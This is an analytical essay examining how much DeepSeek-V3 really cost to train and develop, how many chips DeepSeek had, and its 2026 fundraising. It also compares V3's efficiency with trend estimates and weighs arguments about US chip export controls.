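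The price of $2 per hour is the weakest part of the calculation because it assumes a rent that DeepSeek probably did not pay. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the semiconductor consulting firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers. The final run would cost $2.8 million at $1 per hour and $8.4 million at $3, both far below hundreds of millions of dollars.

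### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues published the most influential of the larger estimates on January 31, 2025. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. CSIS lists the numbers behind this estimate and adds the 10,000 older A100s. The chips differ so much in speed that it helps to convert them into the number of H100s that would do the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic:

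| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Arithmetic compared with an H100 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 32% | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,700 |

More than half of the 50,000 Hopper chips were H20s, which are poorly suited to training. Together, all the Hopper chips had about as much arithmetic power as 24,500 H100s.

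Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. That would be twice as much computing power, all from chips that were illegal to export to China. The article *DeepSeek* on the German technology news site heise online suggests that Wang may have mistaken a count of all Hopper chips for a count of H100s. Patel and colleagues also reject his figure.

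SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of chips is also uncertain. According to CSIS, it relied on anonymous industry sources, so outsiders can't check it. The supposed H100s are especially hard to verify because they would have had to be smuggled. High-Flyer and DeepSeek also shared the chips, which were spread across several locations and used for trading, answering users' questions, research and training. Nobody outside the two companies knows what share DeepSeek could use to develop models.

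Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's computing needs out of its January paper to hide that it owned more chips than it admitted. Later evidence does not support this. In September, DeepSeek reported that the training runs had needed only 512 H800s. A determined sceptic may discount DeepSeek's own figure, but the runs were small enough to be plausible on the cluster it had already described.

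On the day its shares fell, Nvidia said DeepSeek's work used computing power that fully complied with the export rules. This contradicts the claim about H100s, but Nvidia had an interest in saying so, and its statement did not cover how many chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek still says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

A better check appeared in July 2026, when a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors began to circulate. According to a digest of the transcript on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips. That is not far below SemiAnalysis's total from a year and a half earlier, if the H20s and A100s are weighted by how much computing they can do. The comparison is rough, because Liang may have left out chips that High-Flyer used, and he was raising money and had reason to stress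 how little computing power DeepSeek had. But both figures suggest that DeepSeek had roughly ten times as many chips as it used to train V3, and neither fits the claim of 50,000 H100s.

### What the larger sums measure

SemiAnalysis valued the servers at about $1.6 billion and estimated a further $944 million for operating them. It was more confident of a lower figure, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware over the years. News reports set these sums against the $5.6 million as though one of them had to be wrong, but they measure different things:

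| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Rent for the GPU time of V3's final run | Experiments, earlier models, staff |
| Over $500 million | Money spent on hardware over the companies' history, as a minimum | Operating costs, staff |
| $1.6 billion | Purchase cost of all the servers | Operating costs, staff |
| $944 million | Cost of operating those servers | Purchase cost, staff |

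The $1.6 billion is the cost of servers that DeepSeek still had after training V3 and could use to train its next model or serve customers. Adding it to the $5.6 million would count some of the cost twice, because that figure is based on rent, which already includes a share of what the owner paid for the chips. Patel and colleagues say that treating the cost of the final run as the full cost is like mistaking one item in a product's bill of materials for the cost of the whole product.

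SemiAnalysis's own numbers lend some support to the $2 price. If the $944 million covers four years of operation, servers and operation together cost about $2.5 billion for 60,000 chips, or roughly $1.20 per chip per hour over those four years. An H800 costs more than the average chip in that fleet, and no chip is busy all the time, so an hour of use would cost more than that, and a price of around $2 seems reasonable.

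$5.6 million was not enough to train a model like V3 from scratch. The servers cost about $27,000 per chip, so V3's cluster of 2,048 chips cost around $55 million. DeepSeek used the cluster for less than two months to train V3. Another company could have rented a similar cluster for that long, if one was available, but it would also have needed DeepSeek's software, data and settings, which DeepSeek had worked out in experiments that the $5.6 million does not cover.

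### What it cost to develop V3

Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that the compute used in a final training run is a good measure of how efficiently a model learns, but that giving it a market price and calling this the cost of the model is deceptive. CSIS agrees that it is a good measure but defends DeepSeek because the company clearly stated what its figure included. The defence is fair, since DeepSeek printed this warning on the same page as the figure and most people who repeated the figure left the warning out.

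DeepSeek has never published a development cost for V3. CSIS mentions hundreds of experiments before the final run, and Patel and colleagues write that compressed attention (MLA) alone took a team several months. The twelve test runs behind the comparisons in the V3 report, which are only the ones DeepSeek chose to publish, used nearly a fifth as much compute as V3 itself. At the same price and efficiency, they would have cost about $1 million. A complete account would also include part of the cost of V2 and other earlier models, from which DeepSeek learned how to build V3.

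SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, which would provide 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year, enough for 31 training runs like V3's. If DeepSeek had used a quarter of that time for research in the year before V3, the computing would have been worth $44 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or eight times the cost of the final run. If it had used all of it, the computing would have been worth $175 million. Because the chip count is unconfirmed and the research share is a guess, these figures only indicate a likely order of magnitude.

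SemiAnalysis's totals do not include staff costs, as heise online points out. DeepSeek had about 150 employees, and Patel and colleagues report that it allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million a year. Even if everyone had earned that much, which is very unlikely, salaries would have come to about $200 million a year.

V3 therefore probably cost between several tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars to develop. The lower end is about ten times the $5.6 million figure, and the upper end is far below SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.6 billion for the servers.

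In the leaked transcript, Liang says that research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the long written reasoning that R1 uses, takes very few chips and mainly requires ideas. This fits the small size of R1's training runs. But his claim would not apply to designing a base model like V3, where DeepSeek had to test each change by training models with billions of parameters.

Serving users is a separate expense. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek reported in February 2025 that customers' use of its models brought in $562,027 on an average day, with a profit margin of 545 percent. If the margin means profit divided by cost, running the models cost about $87,000 a day. At that rate, nine weeks of answering questions cost about as much as V3's final training run.

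### How V3 compares with American models

The fairest comparison for V3's $5.6 million is the cost of the final training run of an American model of similar ability, but few American companies publish that figure. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, in the tens of millions of dollars. If it was $30 million, V3's final run cost about a fifth as much, and if it was $60 million, about an eleventh. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, number of training tokens or chip-hours, so outsiders cannot check its cost as they can DeepSeek's.

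Meta's Llama 3 70B can also be compared with V3 because Meta published its size and training data. Epoch AI calculates that it took about twice as much training compute as V3. At V3's pre-training cost per operation, that compute would cost about $11 million. Meta's real cost may well have been different, since it used other chips and 16-bit numbers, but an American company had evidently trained a large model for a sum of the same order. Newspapers did not report it as a revolution, partly because Llama 3 70B scored well below V3 on benchmarks. V3's advantage was therefore larger than the difference in cost.

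| Model | Final-run cost | How reliable the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | $5.6 million | Hours from DeepSeek, price assumed, arithmetic plausible |
| Llama 3 70B | about $11 million | Calculated from its compute at V3's cost per operation |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | tens of millions of dollars | SemiAnalysis's figure, with no published details |

DeepSeek's final training run was thus perhaps two to fifteen times cheaper, depending on the model and the true cost of training Claude. The saving is considerable but far smaller than the ratios people got by dividing an American company's annual budget by $5.6 million. V3 also came out about half a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and training a model of a given ability gets cheaper with time.

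Companies' spending on experiments is harder to compare because American laboratories do not publish how they divide their computing between experiments and final runs. Patel and colleagues argue that Anthropic would not have raised billions of dollars from Google and Amazon if it had needed only the tens of millions for Claude's training. The final run was therefore clearly a small part of Anthropic's spending, but the ratio of experiments to final runs cannot be calculated from the amount raised, because Anthropic also used the money to serve customers, pay its staff and train later models.

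Even if the highest credible estimates are right, DeepSeek was short of computing power by American standards. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had the equivalent of fewer than 28,000 H100s in early 2025. At about the same time, according to CSIS, xAI was running 200,000 H100s in a single cluster in Memphis. In 2026, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power of its American competitors. The highest estimates refute only the idea that a small side project with a few million dollars had matched OpenAI.

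### What DeepSeek's fundraising revealed in 2026

High-Flyer funded all of DeepSeek's work on V3 and R1, with no outside investors. According to Patel and colleagues, this was at first partly because investors saw no business model in DeepSeek. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem.

Liang changed course in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). As late as April, people were talking about raising only $300 million. Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan, and the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside backers. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China's bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) called the deal the largest private financing of an AI company in Chinese history.

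DeepSeek raised a second round within months. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, an article on a Hangzhou news site, cites reports that the company raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) gives similar figures of roughly 100 billion yuan and $86 billion. DeepSeek had not published the terms by November 20, when Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) identified the investors from company registration records. The two rounds together raised more than 150 billion yuan, or over $22 billion.

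Most of the new money seems to be for computing. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper report that DeepSeek wanted the second round to pay for model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least US$12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. That would be almost eighty times the number used to train V3, although the chips are not directly comparable.

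Liang's explanation to investors also differs from what he said in 2024. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, he described computing power as DeepSeek's biggest constraint and said the company lagged American laboratories more in resources than in know-how. Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Sales could not have closed the gap, since ChinaTalk reports that the hypothetical figure Liang gave the investors for 2026 revenue from business customers was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what DeepSeek raised.

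DeepSeek's $22 billion fundraising is evidence against the view, common in early 2025, that the company had found a way to stay near the frontier for a few million dollars per model. Its founder evidently did not believe this either. The fundraising does not show that V3 cost more than DeepSeek reported, because the money is for future models and data centers.

More exact figures may emerge if DeepSeek goes public. According to the Hangzhou article, it has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market and may list in 2027. Chinese companies normally have to publish three years of audited accounts before they list. DeepSeek's would probably go back to 2024, when it trained V3, and include its research and development spending.

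## How V3's efficiency compares with the trend

V3's final training run was perhaps two to fifteen times cheaper than those of comparable American models, all of which were older. Training normally becomes more efficient over time, so V3 departed from the trend only if it saved more than ordinary progress would have in the months between. Testing this requires comparing training compute, because dollar figures also depend on the price of buying or renting chips.

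### V3 and four earlier models

Meta published the size of its Llama models and the amount of data they were trained on, and Alibaba did the same for Qwen2.5 72B, so the usual rule of thumb gives an estimate of their training compute. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, but the true figure for GPT-4 could be much higher or lower.

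| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Compute relative to V3 | Saving expected by V3's release at 3× per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, which gives:

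3^(21 ÷ 12) ≈ 6.8

On this comparison, V3 saved about as much compute as one should have expected. But V3 is the better model, so the sixfold saving understates its gain. Comparing V3 with Llama 3 70B also understates the gain, since Epoch AI describes Llama 3 70B as significantly weaker on benchmarks.

Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives a completely different result. Llama is close to V3 in ability and only five months older, but it took more than eleven times as much compute to train. The factor of 11 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is the ratio of active parameters. The compute ratio is similar because Meta used only slightly more text, 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, which is also about eleven times V3's total.

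### Why the answer depends on the comparison

If general progress alone explained the saving over Llama 3.1 405B, methods would have become about 350 times more efficient each year. That is far beyond any credible estimate, so most of the difference must come from the particular choices Meta and DeepSeek made.

One of these was Meta's decision to build a dense model to keep training simple and stable. In DeepSeek's largest test, sparsity reduced compute by a factor of about 3.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) credits mixture of experts with a factor of only 2, based on earlier literature. Dividing 11.5 by each of these factors leaves a difference of 3.3 to 5.8 times for everything else. Sparsity may explain none of the difference from GPT-4, which was also a mixture of experts according to reports that OpenAI never confirmed.

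Training data also affects the comparison. DeepSeek tested the base versions of three models, before any post-training, under the same conditions:

| Test | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction on the Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
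| MATH (competition mathematics) | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 90.1 | 72.5 | 89.2 |

Three months before V3 came out, Qwen2.5 72B beat Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, MATH and the Chinese exams with about a fifth of the training compute. Qwen2.5 72B is a dense model, so sparsity can't be the reason. It is also much worse than Llama at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that Alibaba's training data contained more of the material these tests cover. Llama 3.1 405B was therefore easy to beat on such tests even before V3.

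V3's saving seems more general, since V3 predicts the text in the Pile almost as well as Llama. Even this test may favor V3 a little, because the Pile contains a lot of code and scientific writing, and DeepSeek had raised the share of code and mathematics in its training data.

The saving also depends on the test. V3 is slightly behind Llama in text prediction and reading comprehension, so its saving on those tests is less than a factor of 11.5. In mathematics it is far ahead, so Meta would have needed much more compute than it used, or different data, to match it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes the same problem in image recognition research. If researchers pick a score that is easy to reach, better algorithms seem to matter little, because older models would also have reached it with more compute, but if the score is hard to reach, algorithms seem to explain almost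 all the progress.

Some developers also deliberately train a model with more compute than its ability requires. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found with their Chinchilla model that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B received more than 200, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Comparing V3 with it therefore makes V3 look somewhat more efficient than it was. Llama 3.1 405B received only about 39 tokens per parameter, so this practice explains little of its high compute. V3 received 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. Chinchilla's rule comes from dense models, so it doesn't establish which of V3's two ratios should be compared with 20.

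Finally, companies often wait to release models after training them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about 27 months before DeepSeek trained V3. Over that period, a threefold improvement per year would give a saving of about 12-fold instead of 6.8-fold. V3's sixfold saving would fall short of that unless one also counts its greater ability.

### Amodei's case that V3 was on trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument that V3 was not unusual in January 2025. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes progress as a curve that relates a model's ability to the cost of training it. Each improvement in method shifts the curve, so the same money buys a better model. Amodei says that every leading company regularly finds such improvements, and that most raise efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and very occasionally one by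 10.

His argument about V3 has three steps:

1. The cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of about 4 per year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less.
2. V3 was worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o, by an amount that corresponds to a further factor of about 2 in cost.
3. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about 8 times less than the American models of a year earlier.

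Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", and concludes from this that V3 was on trend at best. He praises DeepSeek's engineering, especially the smaller KV cache and the use of mixture of experts. In his view, the news was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

The second step is the weakest. Amodei introduces the factor of 2 with "let's say", and it doubles the saving he counts as normal. Without it, a model on the trend would cost at most 4 times less than Sonnet, so V3 would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. Amodei was also writing about a competitor, in an essay meant to defend export controls.

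His rate of 4x per year is a guess that combines better algorithms with better chips and better use of them. An earlier paper by his team put the algorithmic part at 1.68x per year in 2020, though he thinks algorithmic progress has sped up considerably since.

Patel and colleagues reached a similar view by comparing V3 with GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. They were not surprised that V3 matched it seven months later with less compute. But even a steady fall in cost depends on developers' work, and they add that DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and ability, a point Amodei's argument tends to obscure.

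We can't be sure DeepSeek was first, because the training compute of some competing models is secret. Patel and colleagues themselves point out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price. Google published its model's scores on three benchmarks, all better than R1's. A low price doesn't prove low training compute, but Google may well have been as efficient as DeepSeek without disclosing its methods.

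Epoch AI compared V3 with models from the leading American laboratories and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a six-month lag is a factor of about 1.7, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have trained a model like V3 with roughly 40 percent less compute. Epoch did not publish a calculation to support its guess, but it had less reason than Amodei to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

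### Newer estimates of the yearly rate

The trend test also depends on the factor of 3, which comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 per year, also from a 2024 study. Researchers have since tried to measure the rate with newer models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model a single ability score C and every benchmark a difficulty, and chose the values that best reproduced the published results. They then related ability to training compute:

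C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k shows how much ability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Llama models, because the members of each generation share methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of:

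e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this figure is 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. Using k from the Llama 3.1 models alone gives a factor of 20 per year, while using k from the Llama 2 models gives 4. Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of 9. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, whose own training compute understates the total compute used to produce them.

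Their scale also makes it possible to correct for V3 being better than GPT-4. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o scores 1.77. If V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, as DeepSeek's tests suggest, the difference is worth a factor of:

e^(0.17 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 2.75

With GPT-4's methods, OpenAI would have needed 2.75 times GPT-4's compute to match V3, or about 17 times what DeepSeek used. The values of k from the three Llama generations give factors from 14 to 25. Over 21 months, a factor of 17 is an improvement of about 5 times per year, faster than the old baseline of 3 but slightly slower than the new estimate of 6.

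Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, 2026) separated the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. They used the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to estimate how much of each score was due to compute, release date and developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, almost the same period as between GPT-4 and V3, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5 per year. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor was 11.

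DeepSeek does not stand out in their main results. Its models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, compared with 60 times for Microsoft's. DeepSeek's advantage was the smallest among the ten major companies and was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's figure averages all of its models in the data, large and small, so it does not prove that V3 was inefficient. Their stated formula for compute also does not distinguish active from inactive parameters. If they counted all of V3's parameters, they overstated its compute by a factor of eighteen.

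Their separate results for 61 large models fit the other evidence better. The coefficients imply that DeepSeek needed about a seventh of Meta's compute for the same score, and that OpenAI needed about a quarter of DeepSeek's. The comparison with OpenAI is weak because it relies on outside guesses about the size of OpenAI's models and the difference is within the margin of error. But the ranking agrees with Epoch AI's judgment that DeepSeek was behind the leading American laboratories, and it helps explain why V3 looks impressive next to Llama.

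Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly the compute needed to match an older level of ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tracked which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 per year across levels, while an average weighted by the author's judgment gave a factor of 60. For the following year, the author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

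A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found rates of 16× to 26× per year plausible for benchmark scores but thought they overstated real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. V3 is also the wrong model to compare with such a rate, because DeepSeek was trying to build the best model it could. A developer who only wanted to match GPT-4 by December 2024 would have trained a much smaller model.

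All of these studies infer progress from finished models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify its causes by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved less than a factor of 2, and together they saved less than the product of their separate savings. The largest exception was the transformer, which needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower level that takes more compute. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data account for 88 percent of the gains between 2012 and 2023 that the researchers could explain.

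These two gains grow with the size of the training run, so a laboratory that only scales up may appear to discover better methods, and the measured rate depends on which older method is the baseline. V3, GPT-4 and the Llama models are all transformers, so they share the largest gain, and V3's advantage must have come from smaller improvements and from data. The result is less certain at V3's scale because Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments below 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³.

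Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data probably explains most of the recent gains in efficiency. Its best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold per year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. At the tenfold rate, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large. Carefully filtered text and text written by other models may account for much of the remaining gain.

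The estimates lead to very different expectations for the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3:

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Expected saving over 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older baseline | Pre-training compute, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers on MMLU-Pro | about 3.5 | 9 |
| Amodei | Cost of training, including better chips | about 4 | 11 |
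| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given ability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 23 |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 56 |
| MIRI | Least compute yet for a given ability | 16 to 60 | 130 to 1,300 |

After correcting for ability, V3's saving over GPT-4 was about 17-fold. That is more than the three lowest estimates of the trend imply and less than the others, so V3 was most likely on the existing trend. It could have been ahead by a factor of about 2, but the data can't support the claim that DeepSeek had improved efficiency tenfold beyond what others were achieving.

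### Later models with similar efficiency

Amodei predicted that American companies would soon show the same savings. Several developers have since published enough about their models to allow a rough check:

| Model | Release | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (operations) | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 (H800) |
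| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 17 | about 22 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 (H100) |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | not published |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 5.1 | not published | not published | 2.1 (H100) |

Kimi K2 is the closest match to V3. Moonshot AI used V3's basic design with more experts, and reported better results than V3's on most tests with about 10 percent less compute. If the compute needed for equal ability falls by a factor of 3 per year, it should have roughly halved in the seven months between the two models. K2's saving was much smaller, so it continued the trend only to the extent that it was better than V3.

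OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, so the fair comparison is with V3 and R1 together, which took about 2.9 million GPU-hours. The OpenAI model took 2.1 million, and OpenAI reported results close to those of o4-mini, one of its later reasoning models. The saving may be smaller than it looks if gpt-oss learned from larger OpenAI models. Meta did train Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, which it never released. In Meta's own tests, Maverick performed about as well as an updated version of V3.

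Within eight months, three other companies had trained models of roughly V3's class or better with less compute or fewer GPU-hours, so DeepSeek's lead over other publishers of open models was short. But DeepSeek had explained its methods in detail, so it is unclear how soon the others would have matched its efficiency on their own.

Developers were still using those methods in 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from the chip maker AMD with 2.8 billion active parameters. Like V3, it has a mixture of small and shared experts, a bias for balancing them, and an extra module for predicting a second token. It also uses a modified form of MLA. Training on 7.1 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a twenty-eighth of V3's compute, so the model can't be used to judge efficiency at V3's scale. AMD's engineers also found a new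 way to reduce the communication problem that DeepSeek had worked on. They made pre-training 12.7 percent faster by rearranging the connections between layers so that chips can calculate while data are in transit.

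## Whether better algorithms can replace chips, as argued since R1

V3's savings were roughly on trend, but this did not settle the argument about chips, because people who agreed that V3 was efficient drew opposite conclusions about American export controls.

### The claim that the controls failed or backfired

According to *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, DeepSeek showed that cutting-edge AI no longer depends only on vast computing resources and advanced chips. A commentator wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 came "contrary to what export controls promised" and showed how quickly China can innovate around hardware restrictions. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND, an American policy institute, argued that limits on chips had pushed firms like DeepSeek to optimize, which made their models cheaper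 to train and run. About a year after R1, the security news site The Cipher Brief reported that Chinese businesses were "rapidly decoupling AI progress from sheer hardware volume".

The claim that the controls failed is hard to reconcile with the claim that they spurred efficiency. A chip shortage could have made DeepSeek economize only if the controls were restricting its supply. A critic can still argue that the controls hurt DeepSeek at first and helped it later, but that argument holds only if the extra efficiency outweighs the lost compute.

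Only one of V3's main techniques was clearly a response to the chip rules, so its engineering offers little support for the idea that the controls caused the model's efficiency. Amodei also denies that the controls were the main cause, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies. He guessed that its reported 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of 2 to 3 of what the major American laboratories had, and of xAI's Memphis cluster. But DeepSeek's chips had only the arithmetic power of about 24,500 H100s, so by his figure for xAI, the Memphis cluster had four to six times as much.

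Gregory Allen, who wrote the longer CSIS analysis of DeepSeek and export controls, also argues that the controls could improve the American position even if they did not slow any Chinese laboratory. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand after 2022, so every chip it sold in China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere, usually in the United States. This argument is sound only while Nvidia cannot meet demand.

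### Whether the controls had taken hold

Some commentators concluded from R1 that Washington should lift the controls. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, two RAND researchers, replied that DeepSeek's success showed the need for smarter controls. In an article for ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang argued that real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. V3 ran on H800s, which Amodei thinks Nvidia had probably shipped before the ban.

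Amodei also doubted that anyone designed the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He was concerned with the millions of chips he expected it would take to build AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion. He also took DeepSeek's reported mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because otherwise, he reasoned, the company would have bought only H100s. This argument relies on SemiAnalysis's unconfirmed count.

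People who say it is too early to judge the controls can explain away any result unless they also say when the effect should appear. Amodei did so roughly, expecting the controls to widen the gap in chips greatly with the next generation of clusters. Allen likewise expected the largest effects in the next rounds of growth in computing power. The gap was large in late 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that in 2027 the United States will have about 6 to 7 times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad, or 12 times as much if Washington enforces strict controls. These projections don't isolate the effect of the controls, because American companies also had far more money to spend on chips.

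Liang's statements suggest that the controls restricted DeepSeek earlier than Amodei's account implies. When Liang said in July 2024 that chip bans, not money, were the problem, DeepSeek already had the H800s it would use to train V3, but a lab can have enough chips for one training run and too few for its larger plans. His remarks to investors showed that by 2026 money had become a constraint as well.

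Liang also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS attributes this gap to using the H800 instead of the H100. But V3's utilization was normal for a large training run, which does not fit so large a gap between the chips. The gap would be easier to explain if Liang was also including the effects of weaker methods and data.

### Serving users takes more chips than one training run

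A company trains a model once but needs computing power for every answer the model gives. In June 2024, half a year before V3, *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) attributed the rationing to a shortage of chips. After R1 became popular, DeepSeek suffered widespread outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks a lack of computing capacity is far more likely.

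A rough calculation shows how quickly the demand for answers can overtake the compute used in training. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ for V3. V3's training compute would therefore pay for about 45 trillion tokens. OpenAI had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to CSIS. If each of them received 10,000 tokens a week from a model like V3:

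400 million × 10,000 = 4 trillion tokens per week

45 trillion ÷ 4 trillion per week ≈ 11 weeks

Every eleven weeks, such a service would perform as many operations as V3's training did. It would use the same amount of chip time even sooner, because chips perform fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they train. Efficient designs such as MLA reduce the number of chips needed per user, but the total still grows with the number of users.

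The outages alone are weak evidence that the controls were to blame, since any company can run short of capacity when users arrive suddenly. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, also had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it was short of GPUs. But OpenAI could buy more of the best chips, whereas DeepSeek had to rent them, smuggle them or use weaker ones. Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, quoted by CSIS, said in February 2025 that running models would become the main use of computing power, and that AI still required computing power despite DeepSeek's success.

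### Who gains from a published method

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained a year before V3 why efficiency helps followers and leaders alike. In their model, a system's performance p depends on its compute budget b through a function f, which stands for the quality of the available methods:

p = f(b)

Better methods raise f at every budget, with two consequences:

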